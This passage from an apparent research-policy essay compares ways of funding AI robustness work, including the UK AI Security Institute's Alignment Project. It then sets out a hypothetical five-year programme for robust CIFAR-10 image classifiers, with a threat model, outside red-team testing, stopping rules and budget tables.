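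The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, takes an approach closer to linked small groups. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million and access to computing. The institute publishes a list of problems in making AI systems behave as intended, and researchers in any country can propose ways to work on them. By early 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, with contributions from companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, and had chosen about 60 projects. This spreads the money over many ideas, which suits a young field. But nobody is responsible for combining the results into one working system, and companies that contribute may be reluctant to support work that embarrasses them.

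### A five-year robustness programme

These structures are easier to compare on the same task. Suppose a sponsor wants a robust classifier for photographs like those in CIFAR-10. The targets, prices and staff numbers below are assumptions, not estimates from an existing programme.

Under the threat model, the attacker has the classifier's weights, code and a full description of the defence. The attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 and can use 20,000 chip-hours per defence, or two for each of 10,000 photographs. People then look at every altered photograph that fooled the classifier. If most viewers no longer see the original object, the testers drop that photograph from the score. By this measure, the Lawrence Livermore team's best classifier reaches 79.49%. The programme's target is 90%, which is below the team's estimate of 96.46% for humans.

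Every year, two outside teams attack the programme's best defences, and each defence is given the lower of its two scores. The teams use photographs the builders have never seen, and they attack the old leading classifier on the same photographs in case these are easier or harder than earlier ones. They also try one kind of change that the builders do not know about beforehand, such as fog or a printed patch. A defence passes this test if it does at least as well as the old leader.

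With n photographs in each test, the margin of error for the difference between two scores, p₁ and p₂, is about

1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

For scores of 80% and 82% on 10,000 photographs, the margin of error for the difference is 1.1 percentage points. Testing both classifiers on the same photographs would usually reduce it. A gain of two points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and the stopping rules use it as the first meaningful threshold.

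| End of year | Requirement in the outside test | If the programme falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attackers can reproduce the old leader's known weaknesses | Repair the test before starting large training runs |
| 2 | At least one defence beats the old leader by two points | Publish everything and close |
| 3 | 84% | Drop all but the two best approaches |
| 4 | 87% | Start no new training; document the results |
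| 5 | 90% | Close and report how far the work got |

Each year, if a defence scores ten points lower in the outside test than in the builders' own test, its team gets no more compute until it can explain the difference. This should discourage builders from fooling themselves with weak attacks. Builders receive steady salaries, and only attackers earn bonuses for what they break, in line with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

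The budget assumes that an FRO runs the programme.

| Item | Assumption | Five-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 18 people at $350,000 a year each, including taxes and benefits | $31.5 million |
| Management and administration | 3 people at $200,000 a year each | $3.0 million |
| Compute | 128 leading chips, rented all year at $2.50 an hour each | $14.0 million |
| Outside attackers | Two teams at $500,000 a year each, including their compute | $5.0 million |
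| Bonuses for broken defences | $400,000 a year | $2.0 million |
| New photographs and human checks | $200,000 a year | $1.0 million |
| Offices, legal work and travel | $700,000 a year | $3.5 million |
| Closing costs | Half a year's pay for all 21 staff | $3.5 million |
| Reserve | 10% of everything above | $6.3 million |
| **Total** | | **$69.8 million** |

The total is within Rodriques and Marblestone's range for an FRO. If each of the 128 chips ran at 40% of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they could do about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations a year, roughly a hundred times as many as the whole Lawrence Livermore study used. By that study's formula, this is far too few to match people through scale alone, so the team would have to use most of them to try new methods.

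Stopping after the second year would cost about $27.5 million, including the closing payments. If the sponsor thought that there was a 60% chance of stopping then, and otherwise expected to spend the full amount, the expected cost would be

0.6 × $27.5 million + 0.4 × $69.8 million = $44.4 million

If the programme has a 10% overall chance of reaching its target, success would need to be worth at least $444 million to justify it, ignoring the value of partial results. No single company could expect to earn that much from a published method, so the sponsor would probably have to be a government or a donor.

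An ARPA-type programme or a network of small groups could use the same threat model, tests and compute. The table shows how each structure would spend the $6.9 million annual staff budget. In the last two columns, $900,000 of that pays for a three-person office.

| | FRO | ARPA-type programme | Linked small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the staff budget | 21 full-time employees | Six teams at $1 million a year each, cut to three at $2 million after year 2 | 20 groups at $300,000 a year each |
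| Who chooses the methods | The director | Each team, after the manager has selected it | Each group |
| After a defence fails | The director moves people within days | The manager shifts money at the next review | The group decides whether to continue |
| Who builds the final system | The whole staff | The best remaining team | The central office, if the groups cooperate |
| Main danger | One bad choice affects everyone | Teams put their own papers or patents first | Nobody does the tedious repairs |

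The arrangements with outside teams need no closing payments, because the researchers already have employers. But if universities kept 30% of the $30 million in awards to cover buildings and administration, that would come to about $9 million, compared with $3.5 million for the FRO's own offices and legal work.

The stopping rules would also be harder to enforce in a network. A manager can end a contract after a bad result, but if 20 professors voted on whether to continue, the result would affect their own students' salaries. An outside sponsor should therefore decide whether to continue, even if the groups choose everything else.

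The budget would not cover a similar programme on large language models. Gleave estimated that training a fairly large model on filtered data would cost about $2 million, so the compute budget would pay for only seven such runs. A programme of this kind would need a company's cooperation, a national supercomputer or a shared international laboratory.

For image classifiers, the sponsor could start with six outside teams, which would spend two years searching for promising methods, and then have an FRO develop the best one. This follows the order in Aghion and colleagues' model, in which researchers have freedom early on and are directed later. The handover would be the riskiest point, because the people who found the method might stay at their universities or accept a company's offer, leaving the FRO to develop a defence that its own staff did not fully understand.
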